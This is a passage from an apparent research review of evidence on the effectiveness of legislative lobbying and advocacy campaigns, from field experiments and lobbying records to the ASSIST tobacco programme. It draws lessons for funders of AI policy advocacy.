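Legislators also respond to evidence about what their constituents as a whole think. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. This method helps an advocate only in districts that agree with the advocate, because the results push legislators towards whatever voters think. However, Kalla (2018),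 in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found that most state legislators do not care to learn what the public thinks. Both findings could be true if legislators use polls they are given but rarely look for them.

Magee (2020) concluded in *Experiments in Advocacy*, a review for the education advocacy group 50CAN, that grassroots lobbying works and that small numbers of people can make a big difference. That is a fair reading for low-profile bills in state legislatures. Bergan expects smaller effects on issues that are prominent or divide the parties, since the issue studied, bullying in schools, had little press coverage and no clear party line.

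*Writing Your Representatives* also estimates the cost of reversing the outcome of a vote, based on the two Bergan experiments but with smaller effects, to be cautious. The median estimates are $440,000 in Michigan, $3.1 million in California and $58 million in Congress, where a million dollars would therefore buy a 1 in 58 chance of reversing one outcome. The 90% range for Congress runs from $4 million to $500 million. Both experiments took place in state legislatures, so the paper scales the Michigan figure up by population and doubles the result because Congress attracts more attention. It also gives every message in a campaign of normal size the same value, which doesn't fit the Michigan finding that 65 calls did no more than 22.

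Scaling up causes another problem. Legislators have reason to heed a large volume of messages when it is hard to produce, because it then shows that many voters care. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) points out that technology has made large volumes of messages easy to send. A congressional office that already receives thousands of messages a week, many of them form letters, learns much less from another three messages than a New Hampshire legislator did.

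### AI material in legislators' inboxes

Only one of these experiments concerned AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*) worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only basic information about the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic and international competition or social and ethical effects. All of them invited the legislator to a webinar.

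The outcome was engagement, measured by clicks on the links and by webinar registration or attendance. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, a 34% increase would mean 13.4%. Legislators responded equally well to the economic and ethical messages, regardless of party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

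For a group with a good mailing list, this is a cheap way to find interested offices. But a click is several steps away from a position on a bill. The experiment also took place about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had heard from anyone about AI, and most states have since passed AI laws. Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, notes that early AI policymaking looked bipartisan and that later developments have put this in doubt. If the parties do take opposite sides, AI will lose the bipartisan character that probably made legislators so responsive to phone calls about the Michigan bill. No one appears to have published a newer randomised experiment on how legislators respond to AI advocacy.

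### What a null result can rule out

A null result is one that can't be distinguished from zero, and how informative it is depends on its confidence interval. The average of the three usable estimates from Camp and colleagues' experiments, with more weight on the more precise ones, is −1.2 percentage points, with an interval of about −3 to 0.7. Taken literally, that excludes a gain of even one point from such contacts. But the average mixes cosponsorships with tweets, and tweets were so rare that a one-point gain would have increased them by about a third.

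Even a gain of one percentage point may be worth funding. If a briefing costs $200, that gain means one more supporter for every $20,000. The interval for the veterans' advocate easily includes an effect of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 22,000 legislator-bill pairs in each group, which would require covering six bills with every state legislator in the country.

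These limits are more severe in Congress. Suppose an advocacy organisation lobbied a random half of the 435 House members before a close vote. The standard error would be nearly 5 percentage points, so the effect would have to be about 13 points for the organisation to have a good chance of detecting it. Accounting for each member's party and past votes would make the estimate more precise, but not enough to detect a change of one or two points. Detecting a shift of two lawmakers in 40, as in the invented grant described earlier, would take about 1,600 lawmakers in each group.

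Small samples also make some of the positive results look better than they are. When an experiment covers 120 or 150 legislators, an estimate usually has to be around 10 percentage points or more to be statistically significant. If researchers publish mainly significant estimates, the published ones will tend to be those that chance has inflated. Since the 10-point estimate for the staffer shrank, a true effect of 4 points for Michigan's phone calls would not be surprising.

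Camp and colleagues make a related point, which statisticians call the piranha problem. Legislators hear from party leaders, lobbyists, reporters and voters, and these influences can't all have large, consistent and independent effects. If three emails add 20 points, 22 phone calls add 12 and a restaurant meal adds 25, a bill that gets all three should gain 57 points. Legislators would constantly change their minds. Large effects are more plausible when few other influences act on a bill.

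### From experiments to laws

Cosponsorships, tweets and clicks are easy to count, but their effect on a bill's chances is unknown and may be small. Only six of the 16 bills in Zelizer's experiment reached the House floor, and only one of those drew any No votes. The other ten typically failed in committee because of their cost, and a few more cosponsors would probably not have saved them. The college lobbyist told Camp and colleagues that tweets would be a big "win" to share with superiors. That explains why a lobbyist would want tweets, but it isn't evidence that they bring in money for colleges. The same doubt applies to the public pledges that some AI policy groups count as results.

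Bergan, Yan, and Butler and Nickerson measured votes, so their results bear more directly on the returns to advocacy. But shifting the votes of 12% of legislators changes the outcome only when the vote is close.

The experiments also excluded some of the most influential legislators. Camp and colleagues excluded party leaders from the northern experiments. In 2016 they did so because the lobbyist was unwilling to have them assigned at random, and in 2018 they also excluded important committee leaders. Zelizer excluded party leaders and the caucus chair. Hall and Deardorff considered leaders and committee chairs especially valuable allies. If a lobbyist had persuaded one chair to hold a hearing but influenced no one else, the experiment would have missed a large effect on the bill.

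Timing and effort also limit what can be concluded from the null results. The lobbyists delivered their research after legislators had largely settled the content of the bills, and Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbying may matter more earlier, when someone is drafting or amending a bill. The treatments were small, consisting of a single meeting in one experiment and one or two emails in the others, sometimes with a copy in the post. *Writing Your Representatives* argues that lobbyists get most of their results through long relationships. This only partly explains the null results, because all three lobbyists already had strong relationships in their legislatures. However, the experiments measured only what one more contact adds to such a relationship, not what the relationship itself is worth.

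A funder sometimes needs to know the effect of added contact. A grant that pays for another round of emails from a well-known lobbyist resembles the treatments in the northern legislature, and the evidence suggests its return is near zero. None of these treatments resembles a grant that pays for a group's first full-time lobbyist.

The other large difference from AI is the amount of opposition. In the veterans experiment, nobody outside the study was lobbying on the bills, and the anti-bullying campaign faced little public controversy. In the contest models, a side gains the most per dollar when other spending is low and outside forces are weak. An AI bill that large companies oppose meets neither condition, so the same phone calls would probably move fewer votes on it than they did in Michigan.

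## Lobbying records and natural experiments

Randomised experiments can show what one more briefing or phone call does, but a grant usually pays for years of work on a bill. To study whole campaigns, researchers have to rely on records of what groups chose to spend, and must allow for the fact that groups spend most on bills that are already likely to move. Some of their studies estimate a policy effect and others a private return. One equation links the two:

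private return per dollar = policy effect per dollar × value of the policy to the spender

A high return can therefore come from a large effect or from a valuable policy.

### Ninety-eight issues over four years

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) studies a sample of ordinary lobbying, because scandals and famous bills give a distorted picture. The team drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the issue they had worked on most recently. The 98 issues ranged from trade with China to Medicaid payments to clinical social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, grouped the advocates on each issue into sides that wanted the same outcome, and followed every issue for four years.

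Policy had not changed on most of the issues, with 68 unchanged after two years and 58 after four. When it did change, the change was usually significant, with 27 significant changes and 13 modest ones after four years. Campaigns also lasted a long time. On 62 of the issues, advocates were at work before the study's first two years and still at work after them.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that money was a weak predictor of who won. On the 64 issues where they could compare lobbying budgets, the side that spent more got its way 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign donations got its way 47% of the time. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. One case was a campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Phone companies paid for the campaign, consumer groups joined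 it, and nobody organised against it. The House passed the bill in May 2000 with two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities that year. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone.

Baumgartner and colleagues do not conclude that money is useless, since several things could hide its effect. Rich groups often join coalitions with poor ones, so the two sides of an issue are more equal in resources than the individual groups are. When one side mobilises, its opponents tend to respond by mobilising too. Existing policy reflects powerful groups' past wins, which leaves them less to win now. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that spending can cancel out overall while a few groups at the top still get their way.

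The issues on which one side had far more money would be a better test of its effect, but there were only 19. The side seeking change won five of the 12 on which it had a large advantage, or 42%. That is about average, since policy changed on 32 of the 80 issues with organised groups on both sides, or 40%. The side defending the status quo won six of the seven on which it had a large advantage. That is better than the usual 60% for defenders, though chance alone would produce a result that good about one time in six. The researchers still take these results as a sign that the wealthier side tends to win.

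The sample is too small to rule out an effect that a funder would care about. With 64 issues, a win rate of 52% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 64%. In the contest model from earlier, where lawmakers' other motives carry a weight of $200 million on each side, a side that spends $50 million against $10 million wins 54% of the time. A study of 64 issues could not distinguish that rate from 50%. Yet each extra $1 million in the same model adds about 0.1 percentage points to a bill's chances, which would justify the spending if the bill were worth more than $1 billion to the public. The study is better evidence against the idea that money reliably buys laws than against the idea that it sometimes changes the outcome.

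In a statistical model that controlled for other factors, resources mattered more, at least at first. Among sides seeking change, moving from the bottom fifth to the top fifth in resources relative to opponents raised the chance of some success within two years from 17% to 32%. After four years the relationship had disappeared. The researchers acknowledge that part of the two-year gap may reflect groups putting money into fights they expected to win. The presidential administration's position mattered at least as much as resources. If the administration opposed a change, the challengers' chance of success fell from 24% to 6%.

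The results for outspent groups are mildly encouraging. Citizen groups spent an average of $178,000 on lobbying, compared with $1.05 million for business corporations. Businesses won 9 of the 11 issues on which they faced unions, but only 9 of 16 against coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations.

### Kang's energy policies

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated lobbying's effect on policy and its private return from the same data, on energy proposals in the 110th Congress (2007–2008). Counting enacted bills is a misleading measure of success, because Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another. One House energy bill failed, for example, but Congress put its solar tax credit into the law that bailed out the banks. Kang therefore used software to compare the wording of bill sections, and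 tracked 538 provisions, called policies, through 445 bills. Congress enacted five of the bills but 45 (8.4%) of the policies.

Kang then identified who had lobbied on each policy, grouping 42 of the most active companies and trade associations into four coalitions for coal, oil and gas, nuclear power, and renewables. Congress enacted 23% of the policies that all four had lobbied on and less than 1% of the rest. Lobbying can't fully explain the difference, because policies with lobbyists on both sides passed more often (14%) than policies with only supporters (8%). Evidently coalitions lobby on policies that Congress is already likely to take up.

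To separate cause from effect, Kang modelled lobbying as a game. Every policy has some chance of passing if nobody lobbies. Each coalition decides whether to pay a small entry cost and take part. Knowing who else has entered, it then decides how much to spend, and stops when the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar in expected benefit. The chance that the policy passes is

p = (π + S) / (1 + S + O)

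Here π is the chance without any lobbying, S grows with supporters' spending and O with opponents'. Doubling a coalition's spending raises its contribution to S or O by only 22%. Lobbying reports do not show how much a coalition spent on each policy, so Kang looked for the values that best reproduced the records of which policies passed, which coalitions lobbied on them and how much each coalition spent in total.

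On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by 0.054 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.415 points. The effect was small partly because opposing lobbyists offset each other, which removed about 20% of their combined effect when both sides lobbied. The main reason, however, is that spending had a tiny effect even without opposition. The four coalitions still earned average returns of 137% to 152%, after subtracting what they spent.

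The coal coalition's lobbying shows that a high return is compatible with a small effect on policy. Kang estimates that the average policy was worth $802 million to the coalition, which spent $291,588 on each policy it lobbied on. A return of 146% means an expected gain of about $717,000, or $425,000 after costs. Since $717,000 is only 0.09% of $802 million, lobbying would produce that gain if it changed the result about once in 1,100 attempts. A charity that spent the same sum to the same effect would have the same chance of changing the result but receive no money if it succeeded. The spending would be worthwhile only if the charity valued the policy at more than about $325 million.

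The 146% is also an average. Kang's model assumes that each coalition spends until its last dollar earns back one dollar, so the marginal return after costs is zero, however high the average is. The effect of each extra dollar on policy also shrinks as spending rises. The table shows Kang's estimates of the most that a lone lobby could achieve at three levels of spending. These maximums apply when a supporter backs a policy that otherwise had no chance, or an opponent fights one that was otherwise certain to pass.

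| Spending on one policy | Gain for a lone supporter (points) | Drop caused by a lone opponent (points) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| $66,000 | 0.017 | 0.40 |
| $3 million | 0.050 | 1.19 |

In Kang's paper, $3 million of lobbying changes a law's chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points, but that estimate is for an opponent. The same spending by a supporter has about a twenty-fourth of that effect. By the same formula, a supporter's first $1 million adds 0.036 points, or one chance in 2,800, and the fourth adds 0.004 points, or one in 23,000. If the law were worth $10 billion to the public, the expected benefit would be $3.6 million from the first million and about $430,000 from the fourth.

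These figures are more pessimistic than most of the earlier examples, partly because of Kang's assumptions. Kang assumes that companies spend the right amount on politics, and infers from their modest budgets that an extra dollar does little. If companies underspend, as Tullock's puzzle suggests they may, each dollar could do more than the model allows. The formula also makes each participant's first dollars the most effective, so ten groups with $100,000 each would have about five times the effect of one group with $1 million, before entry costs. This result follows from the equation Kang chose, and it contradicts the idea that a group must reach a certain size before Congress notices it.

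Kang also notes that the data cover only one industry and one Congress and begin when someone introduces a policy, so the estimate omits any influence lobbyists had on which policies were proposed. Kang excluded environmental groups, which spent $35.2 million, about 6% of what the energy sector spent, so the result doesn't directly measure how well nonprofits lobby.

Kang and Baumgartner's team also differ on whether lobbying has delayed effects. Kang followed the 493 failed policies through the next two Congresses and found that only two became law, both after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Baumgartner's team found that ten more issues went from no change to significant change between the second and fourth years. The findings may differ because Kang followed particular provisions, while Baumgartner's team followed issues, on which a new proposal could succeed after an old one had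 failed. A funder should probably expect work on a defeated bill to help later proposals on the same issue, but not to get the original text passed.

### Blocking bills and setting the agenda

Opponents have a large advantage in Kang's table only at the extremes. For a policy with a typical 8.4% chance of passing, $3 million from a lone opponent would lower the chance by about 0.10 percentage points, and $3 million from a lone supporter would raise it by about 0.05. The opponent's effect is still twice as large, although the difference disappeared when Kang tried another formula. The two-to-one ratio fits Meng and Rode's finding on the climate bill. Opponents need to win at only one stage, and they can rely on a simpler argument, that nobody knows what the change would do.

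Evidence from the states supports the same conclusion. Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin record which organisations support or oppose each bill, and *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) compared these positions with what happened to the bills. Lobbying predicted the outcome, especially when groups lobbied against a bill. It did not predict how legislators voted in committee, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda.

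If lobbying works mainly on the agenda, researchers who look only at votes will miss most of its effect. This may help explain why so many studies of PAC money and roll-call votes found nothing. It would also fit Hall and Deardorff's view that a committee chair is the most useful ally a lobbyist can have. But Butler and Miller's study was observational. Groups that watch a legislature closely may oppose bills they can see are already in trouble, in which case lobbying would predict failure without causing it.

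The US Congress has passed few rules for AI companies, so opponents of federal rules have the advantage of defending the status quo. But most states now have AI laws, so supporters of state regulation have that advantage against a federal preemption bill, which would bar states from making or keeping such rules. On this evidence, supporters of regulation may have more effect per dollar by blocking preemption than by passing a federal safety law, and industry may have more by blocking the safety law than by passing preemption.

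### The 22,000% return

The best-known estimate in this field is a 22,000% return on lobbying for a tax break. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of at most 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) used companies' audited accounts to work out the tax saved, and found that companies that had lobbied for the provision gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. A blog post that quotes the paper, *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), gives the totals in its title. The drug company Eli Lilly alone spent $8.52 million in 2003 and 2004 and gained more than $2 billion, according to *Why do firms lobby?* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2009).

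This is a private return on one successful campaign. Mazza told the Monitor that nobody knows whether it is normal, because researchers can rarely measure the benefit of lobbying so directly. WFIT (2012), a public radio station, noted that some companies probably lose money on lobbying. If companies had spent the same amount lobbying for each of 100 tax breaks and won only this one, their average return would have been $2.20 per dollar. A coalition of large companies, including Apple and Google, later spent $760,000 lobbying for a second tax holiday. It stopped in March 2012, when it saw little political will in Congress, so its return was zero.

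Dividing the whole $62 billion by the cost of lobbying also assumes that the provision had no chance of passing without lobbying. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) describes how the opportunity arose. The World Trade Organization had ruled against an American export subsidy, and in March 2004 the European Union began to impose tariffs that rose every month. Repealing the subsidy would save the US Treasury about $50 billion, and Congress had to decide how to use the money just before an election. Companies with profits abroad competed with exporters, who wanted a different tax break, and Congress gave something to both.

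Suppose that lobbying raised the provision's chance of passing from 50% to 60%. That increase of 10 percentage points was worth $6.2 billion to the companies, so the average return was $22 per dollar instead of $220. The marginal return could be far lower. If the last $1 million added 0.01 percentage points, it was worth $6.2 million to the companies together but only about $200,000 to Eli Lilly, which received about 3% of the savings. If Lilly had spent that $1 million itself, it would have lost about $800,000, even though the group gained. A funder who took 22,000% as the likely return on the next dollar would overestimate the group's return by a factor of 35 and would not receive any of the tax savings.

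Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the marginal return directly. They measured how much lobbying rose between the 2001–02 and 2003–04 Congresses at each of 511 politically active companies with foreign operations. To isolate spending on the tax break, they used an instrument, a factor that affects spending but should not affect the outcome in any other way. They chose how conservative each company's favourite member of Congress was, judged by past donations. They reasoned that a company whose main ally already favoured lower taxes had less need to lobby. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million of tax saved, roughly a seventh of the earlier figure. They say their method produces an upper limit.

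Even $32 million looks much too high as an estimate of lobbying's effect on the law. About 840 companies used the tax break to bring home $312 billion, saving at most about $110 million each on average. For $1 million of lobbying to be worth $32 million to such a company, it would have had to raise the provision's chance of passing by nearly 30 percentage points. Dozens of companies were lobbying, and they can't all have had that effect. The study measured how much money each company brought home, and once the law passed, a company could bring money home whether or not it had lobbied. Companies with larger plans for their foreign profits probably lobbied more and also brought more home, so the estimate may mostly reflect which companies stood to gain.

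### Earmarks, former aides and judges

Natural experiments offer another way to separate cause from effect. Some concern campaign money, but the ones here concern lobbying and persuasion.

De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006), in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, studied universities that lobbied for earmarks, which are sums that Congress sets aside for a named recipient. A university has little control over whether its senator or representative sits on the Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills in each chamber. Universities with no member on either committee got a return close to zero. Those with a senator on the Senate committee got $11 to $17 for each dollar of lobbying, and those with a representative on the House committee got $20 to $36.

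These are average private returns, but the data were consistent with well-placed universities lobbying until the last dollar spent brought in about a dollar. Kang argues that the estimates may be too high, because they assume that a university that didn't lobby would have received nothing and that universities did not compete with each other. The only finding that carries over to a group that wants a regulation instead of a grant is that lobbying worked through a committee member with power over the decision and a reason to help.

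Clients pay lobbyists partly for access to particular politicians. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24%. The lobbyist's knowledge of the issues and of Senate procedure had not changed, so clients must have been paying for the connection. The fall was larger when the departing senator was more powerful.

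This study measures the price of access, not its effect on policy or the private return to the client, and a high price does not prove that access changes laws. Kang notes that the gains from a lobbyist's connection to a politician may go to the lobbyist rather than to the group that hires one. An advocacy group that hires a senator's former aide pays for a connection that can disappear at the next election. The study therefore gives better evidence about how to choose a lobbyist than about how much to spend on lobbying.

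*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) studies a slower kind of influence, economics training for judges. From 1976 to 1999, the legal scholar Henry Manne's institute ran two-week economics courses for federal judges, funded by companies and conservative foundations, and almost half of all federal judges attended. The paper compares attendees' decisions before and after the course with those of judges who had not attended, relying on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often, and gave longer criminal sentences.

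This is an effect on policy, through how courts apply the law, and it lasted for years after a single course. Its funders could not have named in advance the cases it would change. Some doubt remains about causation because judges chose whether to attend, and those who did may already have been moving towards the course's ideas. The study also does not estimate an effect per dollar. But it suggests that the minutes-long briefings in the legislative experiments may be a poor guide to the effects of two weeks of teaching. Advocates of AI regulation could use the same method with officials or judges who will have to interpret AI laws. Opponents could too, and the Manne courses favoured their side of the regulatory argument.

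### Disease groups

Most of this evidence comes from organisations that lobby for money for themselves. Patient groups are closer to AI advocacy groups, since they are nonprofits that ask the government to do something for the public. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (Hegde and Sampat, 2015) examines rare disease patient groups that lobby for research funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States.

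Congress seldom orders the NIH to spend a set amount on a disease, but its committees add "soft earmarks" to the reports that accompany spending bills, urging the agency to do more about a named disease without legally requiring it. Between 1998 and 2008, diseases whose advocacy groups lobbied more received more soft earmarks. Lobbying was also associated with changes in NIH spending, especially for diseases where scientists saw good research opportunities. Hegde and Sampat suggest that the lobbying served partly to give Congress useful information about where money could achieve something.

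A small group could influence an agency's budget by lobbying for committee language, which needs a few friendly committee members and no floor vote on the disease itself. But the evidence is only correlational. A disease that is attracting scientists and press coverage will probably also attract donors to its patient group, so lobbying and research funding could rise together without one causing the other. A gain for one disease may also come out of another's budget, so it may not benefit public health as a whole.

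How closely the comparison holds depends on what an AI group asks for. A group that wants Congress to fund the testing of AI models, or to have an agency study a risk, is in much the same position as a patient group, because few people oppose such requests and companies bear no direct cost. If the group wants Congress to make testing compulsory, it will face opposition from companies that expect to pay for it, whereas no one lobbied against the rare disease groups. The study is therefore stronger evidence for funding modest requests in spending bills than for funding a campaign for binding rules.

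### Which numbers a funder can use

The table sorts the studies by what they measure.

| Study | Outcome | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner and colleagues | Which side got its way on 98 federal issues | Policy effect, as a correlation |
| Butler and Miller | Which bills advanced in three states | Policy effect, as a correlation |
| Kang | Which energy provisions became law | Both |
| Alexander and colleagues | Tax saved | Private return, average |
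| Chen and colleagues | Tax saved | Private return, marginal |
| De Figueiredo and Silverman | Earmarks received | Private return, average |
| Blanes i Vidal and colleagues | Lobbyists' revenue | Price of access |
| Ash and colleagues | Judges' decisions | Policy effect |
| Hegde and Sampat | Committee language and research funding | Policy effect, as a correlation |

Kang is the only one of these researchers to estimate how much a dollar changes a law's chance of passing, and the estimate relies on a model of companies pursuing their own profits. Measuring the effect of public-interest campaigns directly would require funding that reached some places and not others. The nearest example is ASSIST, a federal programme that paid for tobacco control in 17 states.

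## Tobacco: policy campaigns funded in some states and not others

From 1991 to 1999 the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the US government's main agency for cancer research, ran the American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST). The NCI's *The Historical Context* (2020) reports that earlier trials had convinced researchers that they could not cut smoking much by working only on individual smokers. ASSIST therefore paid state health departments to build coalitions that would seek policy changes to make workplaces and public places smoke-free, limit tobacco advertising, reduce sales to minors, and raise cigarette taxes.

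The National Cancer Institute's *American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST) Evaluation* reports that 35 states applied for ASSIST funding. The institute judged 23 of them eligible but could afford only 17. After a two-year planning phase, it gave each state an average of $1.14 million a year. It spent $128 million in all, or about $7.5 million per state, which a large foundation could match. The unfunded states give a rough idea of what would have happened in the funded states without the money, which lobbying records cannot show.

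### The effect on policy

The National Cancer Institute's *Evaluating ASSIST* combined three measures into a policy index: the price of cigarettes, a score for the strictness of smoke-free laws, and the share of indoor workers whose workplaces banned smoking. It calculated how far each state was from the 1992–93 average on each measure, in standard deviations (a unit based on how much states typically differ), and added the three results. For example, a state gained one point if its share of workers in smoke-free workplaces rose by 8.7 percentage points. The table shows the main results, which count Washington, DC as an unfunded state.

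| Measure, 1992–93 to 1998–99 | 17 funded states | 34 unfunded states |
|---|---|---|
| Change in policy index | +4.47 | +3.85 |
| Workers in smoke-free workplaces | 45.6% to 68.6% | 46.8% to 68.5% |
| Change in smoke-free law score | +1.02 | +0.88 |
| Adults who smoke | 25.19% to 22.17% | 24.41% to 22.30% |

Policy became stricter in almost every state, and only slightly faster in the funded ones. The gap in the index is 0.62 points (95% interval about −0.1 to 1.4). After adjusting for education, urban population and region, the effect of funding was not statistically significant (p = .13). Cigarette prices account for roughly 70% of the gap, and smoke-free laws for about 4%.

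Some of the price increases probably had little to do with the coalitions. In March 1994 Michigan's voters approved a plan to replace local property taxes as the main source of school funding, and the plan tripled the state's cigarette tax to 75 cents a pack. Michigan's index rose by 3.6 points that year, which accounts for about a third of the 0.6-point growth in the funded states' average lead over the others.

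The lead also stopped growing early. It was 0.3 points before the campaigns began, 1.1 points in 1994 and 0.9 points at the end of the programme. Stillman and Schmitt, in *The ASSIST Evaluation*, attribute this to other states copying the funded states' methods. Diminishing returns could also explain it, if the coalitions won the easiest changes in their first year.

Comparing the funded states with one another also tests whether more money bought more policy. Total spending per adult ranged from $0.90 in New York to $6.83 in Rhode Island, because New York had about 18 times as many adults but spent only 2.4 times as much. Across the 17 states, spending per adult was almost uncorrelated with the change in the index (about −0.1), while the correlation for total budgets was about 0.3. This would make sense if a campaign to pass a law costs about the same in a small state as in a large one,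 but with only 17 states a correlation of 0.3 could easily be chance.

### The effect on smoking

Adult smoking fell by 3.02 percentage points in the funded states and 2.11 in the others. After the evaluators adjusted for each state's starting level and for residents' age, income, education and similar factors, the gap shrank from 0.91 points to 0.63, with a 90% interval of 0.01 to 1.25. They tested only whether ASSIST had reduced smoking, since nobody expected an increase, and got p = .049. The more common two-sided test would give about .10. Leaving out Washington, DC reduced the gap to 0.53 points.

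The results for cigarette sales were less favourable. The adjusted gap between funded and unfunded states was never more than about 0.3 packs per adult per month, compared with average sales of about 10 packs, and it was not statistically significant (p = .22). This is weak evidence against an effect, because the study had only an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size. An earlier analysis reported lower sales in the funded states, but it did not account for how much states differ from one another.

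It is also unclear how the programme reduced smoking, if it did. The change in a state's policy index had almost no correlation with the change in its smoking rate (−0.05). Maine and Indiana both received funding and had similar gains in the index, but smoking fell by 5.0 points in Maine and 0.8 in Indiana. Smoking fell by 4.4 points in Georgia, which received no funding.

The programme may have worked partly through the press. In 1994 the average newspaper in a funded state ran 18 articles on tobacco policy, compared with 12 in other states, although there are no figures from before the campaigns to show whether this gap was new. Coverage may have mattered in North Carolina, where a 1995 law punished shops only for "knowingly" selling tobacco to minors, which gave them an easy defence. Campaigners took their objections to newspaper editors, and in 1997 the legislature removed the word. Newspapers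 ran 42 editorials on the subject in the six months around the second law, compared with eight around the first. But the evaluators chose this example afterwards, and it does not show that the editorials changed any votes.

Dividing the cost per state by the adjusted gap gives about $12 million for each percentage point by which a state reduced smoking, with an interval from $6 million to more than $700 million. Each extra point on the policy index also cost about $12 million, if the programme caused the whole gap. Prices have roughly doubled since, so either figure would be about $25 million today. These are average costs that exclude money from other sources, and they do not show what an eighteenth state or a second $1 million a year would have achieved.

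### Why the counts of smokers differ

Published estimates of how many fewer people smoked because of ASSIST differ by a factor of more than four, even though they all start from the same 0.63 points.

| Source | Fewer smokers | Apparent method |
|---|---|---|
| News report, 2003 | 104,000 in funded states; 278,700 if every state had taken part | 0.63% of smokers |
| NCI press release and evaluation | 1,213,000 if every state had taken part | 0.63% of adults |
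| NCI cost study, first estimate | 478,860 in funded states | 0.63% of adults |
| NCI cost study, cautious estimate | 119,735 in funded states | A quarter of the first estimate |

The lowest figures come from a news report, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Study*, which credits them to Frances Stillman, who led the evaluation. It gives a national figure of 278,700, while the National Cancer Institute's *Study Shows Strong Tobacco Control Programs and Policies Can Lower Smoking Rates* gives 1,213,000 for the same research. The lower figure seems to confuse percentage points with percent, since it is 0.63% of 44 million, roughly the number of adult smokers at the time. The effect was 0.63 percentage points of the adult population, so the correct calculation is 0.63% of the 192 million adults, or 1,213,000. The journal that published the study printed a correction in September 2004, which may have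 been about this.

The cost study's cautious estimate also assumes that half of those who quit start again, and that half of the rest would have quit within three years anyway. This leaves a quarter of the quitters in the first estimate, at a cost of $1,255 per lasting quitter after adjusting past spending for inflation and interest. The study compares this with five minutes of advice from a doctor, which costs $500 for each person who stops smoking for at least a year.

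None of these counts is as precise as it looks. The 95% interval around 1,213,000 runs from 235,200 more smokers to 2.7 million fewer.

### How good the comparison is

NCI did not choose the states at random. Of the 34 unfunded states, 16 had not applied, 12 were judged ineligible by NCI, and only six were eligible states that NCI could not afford to fund. Those six would have been the fairest comparison, but they are too few for a precise estimate. States that apply for money to fight smoking probably care more about the issue, and some would have acted without the money. Funded and unfunded states had similar smoking rates in 1992–93, but the funded states already had stricter smoke-free laws. Comparing the two groups therefore probably makes the programme look more effective than it was.

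Other states adopted the same methods, which makes ASSIST look less effective. ASSIST held 17 national training workshops, some of them open to states it did not fund, and by 1994 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was paying for tobacco programmes in every state that ASSIST did not cover. Gilpin's *State Facilitating Conditions and Barriers to Implementation of Tobacco Control Programs* compares spending on tobacco control from all sources. In 1998 ASSIST states spent an average of $0.85 per person and other states $0.70. Without Massachusetts, California and Arizona, which spent far more than the rest, the averages were about $0.45 and $0.32. The evaluation therefore mostly compared states that started early and had somewhat more money with states that started late and had somewhat less, so it cannot show what either group would have done with no funding.

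The tobacco industry also opposed the programme. Companies spent about $47 billion on marketing while it ran, 367 times its budget, and their internal documents describe plans against ASSIST itself. In a 1991 memo, the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds considered asking members of Congress from tobacco-growing states to remove the programme's funds or restrict their use. In a 1995 letter, another cigarette maker, Lorillard, asked staff in Wisconsin to tell elected officials that they objected to their taxes funding ASSIST. In Colorado, the industry planned to check whether coalitions had broken the rules on using public money.

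The evaluators could not measure how much the tobacco industry spent in each state, and they suggest that they might have found a larger effect if they had accounted for it. But the lower figure is more useful to a funder in one respect, because it measures the effect after opponents have responded, as they will to the next grant.

### Preemption, ballots and bills

Much of the industry's effort went into preemption. Health campaigners in California first persuaded cities and counties to restrict smoking, which led to a state law that took effect in 1995 and covered nearly all indoor workplaces. Gilpin explains that the industry feared local campaigns because it could not lobby effectively in every community. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, therefore made it a priority for 1994 and 1995 to get all 50 states to pass laws that would accommodate smokers and override local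 rules. AI companies that want Congress to preempt state AI laws would benefit similarly, because they could lobby one legislature instead of 50.
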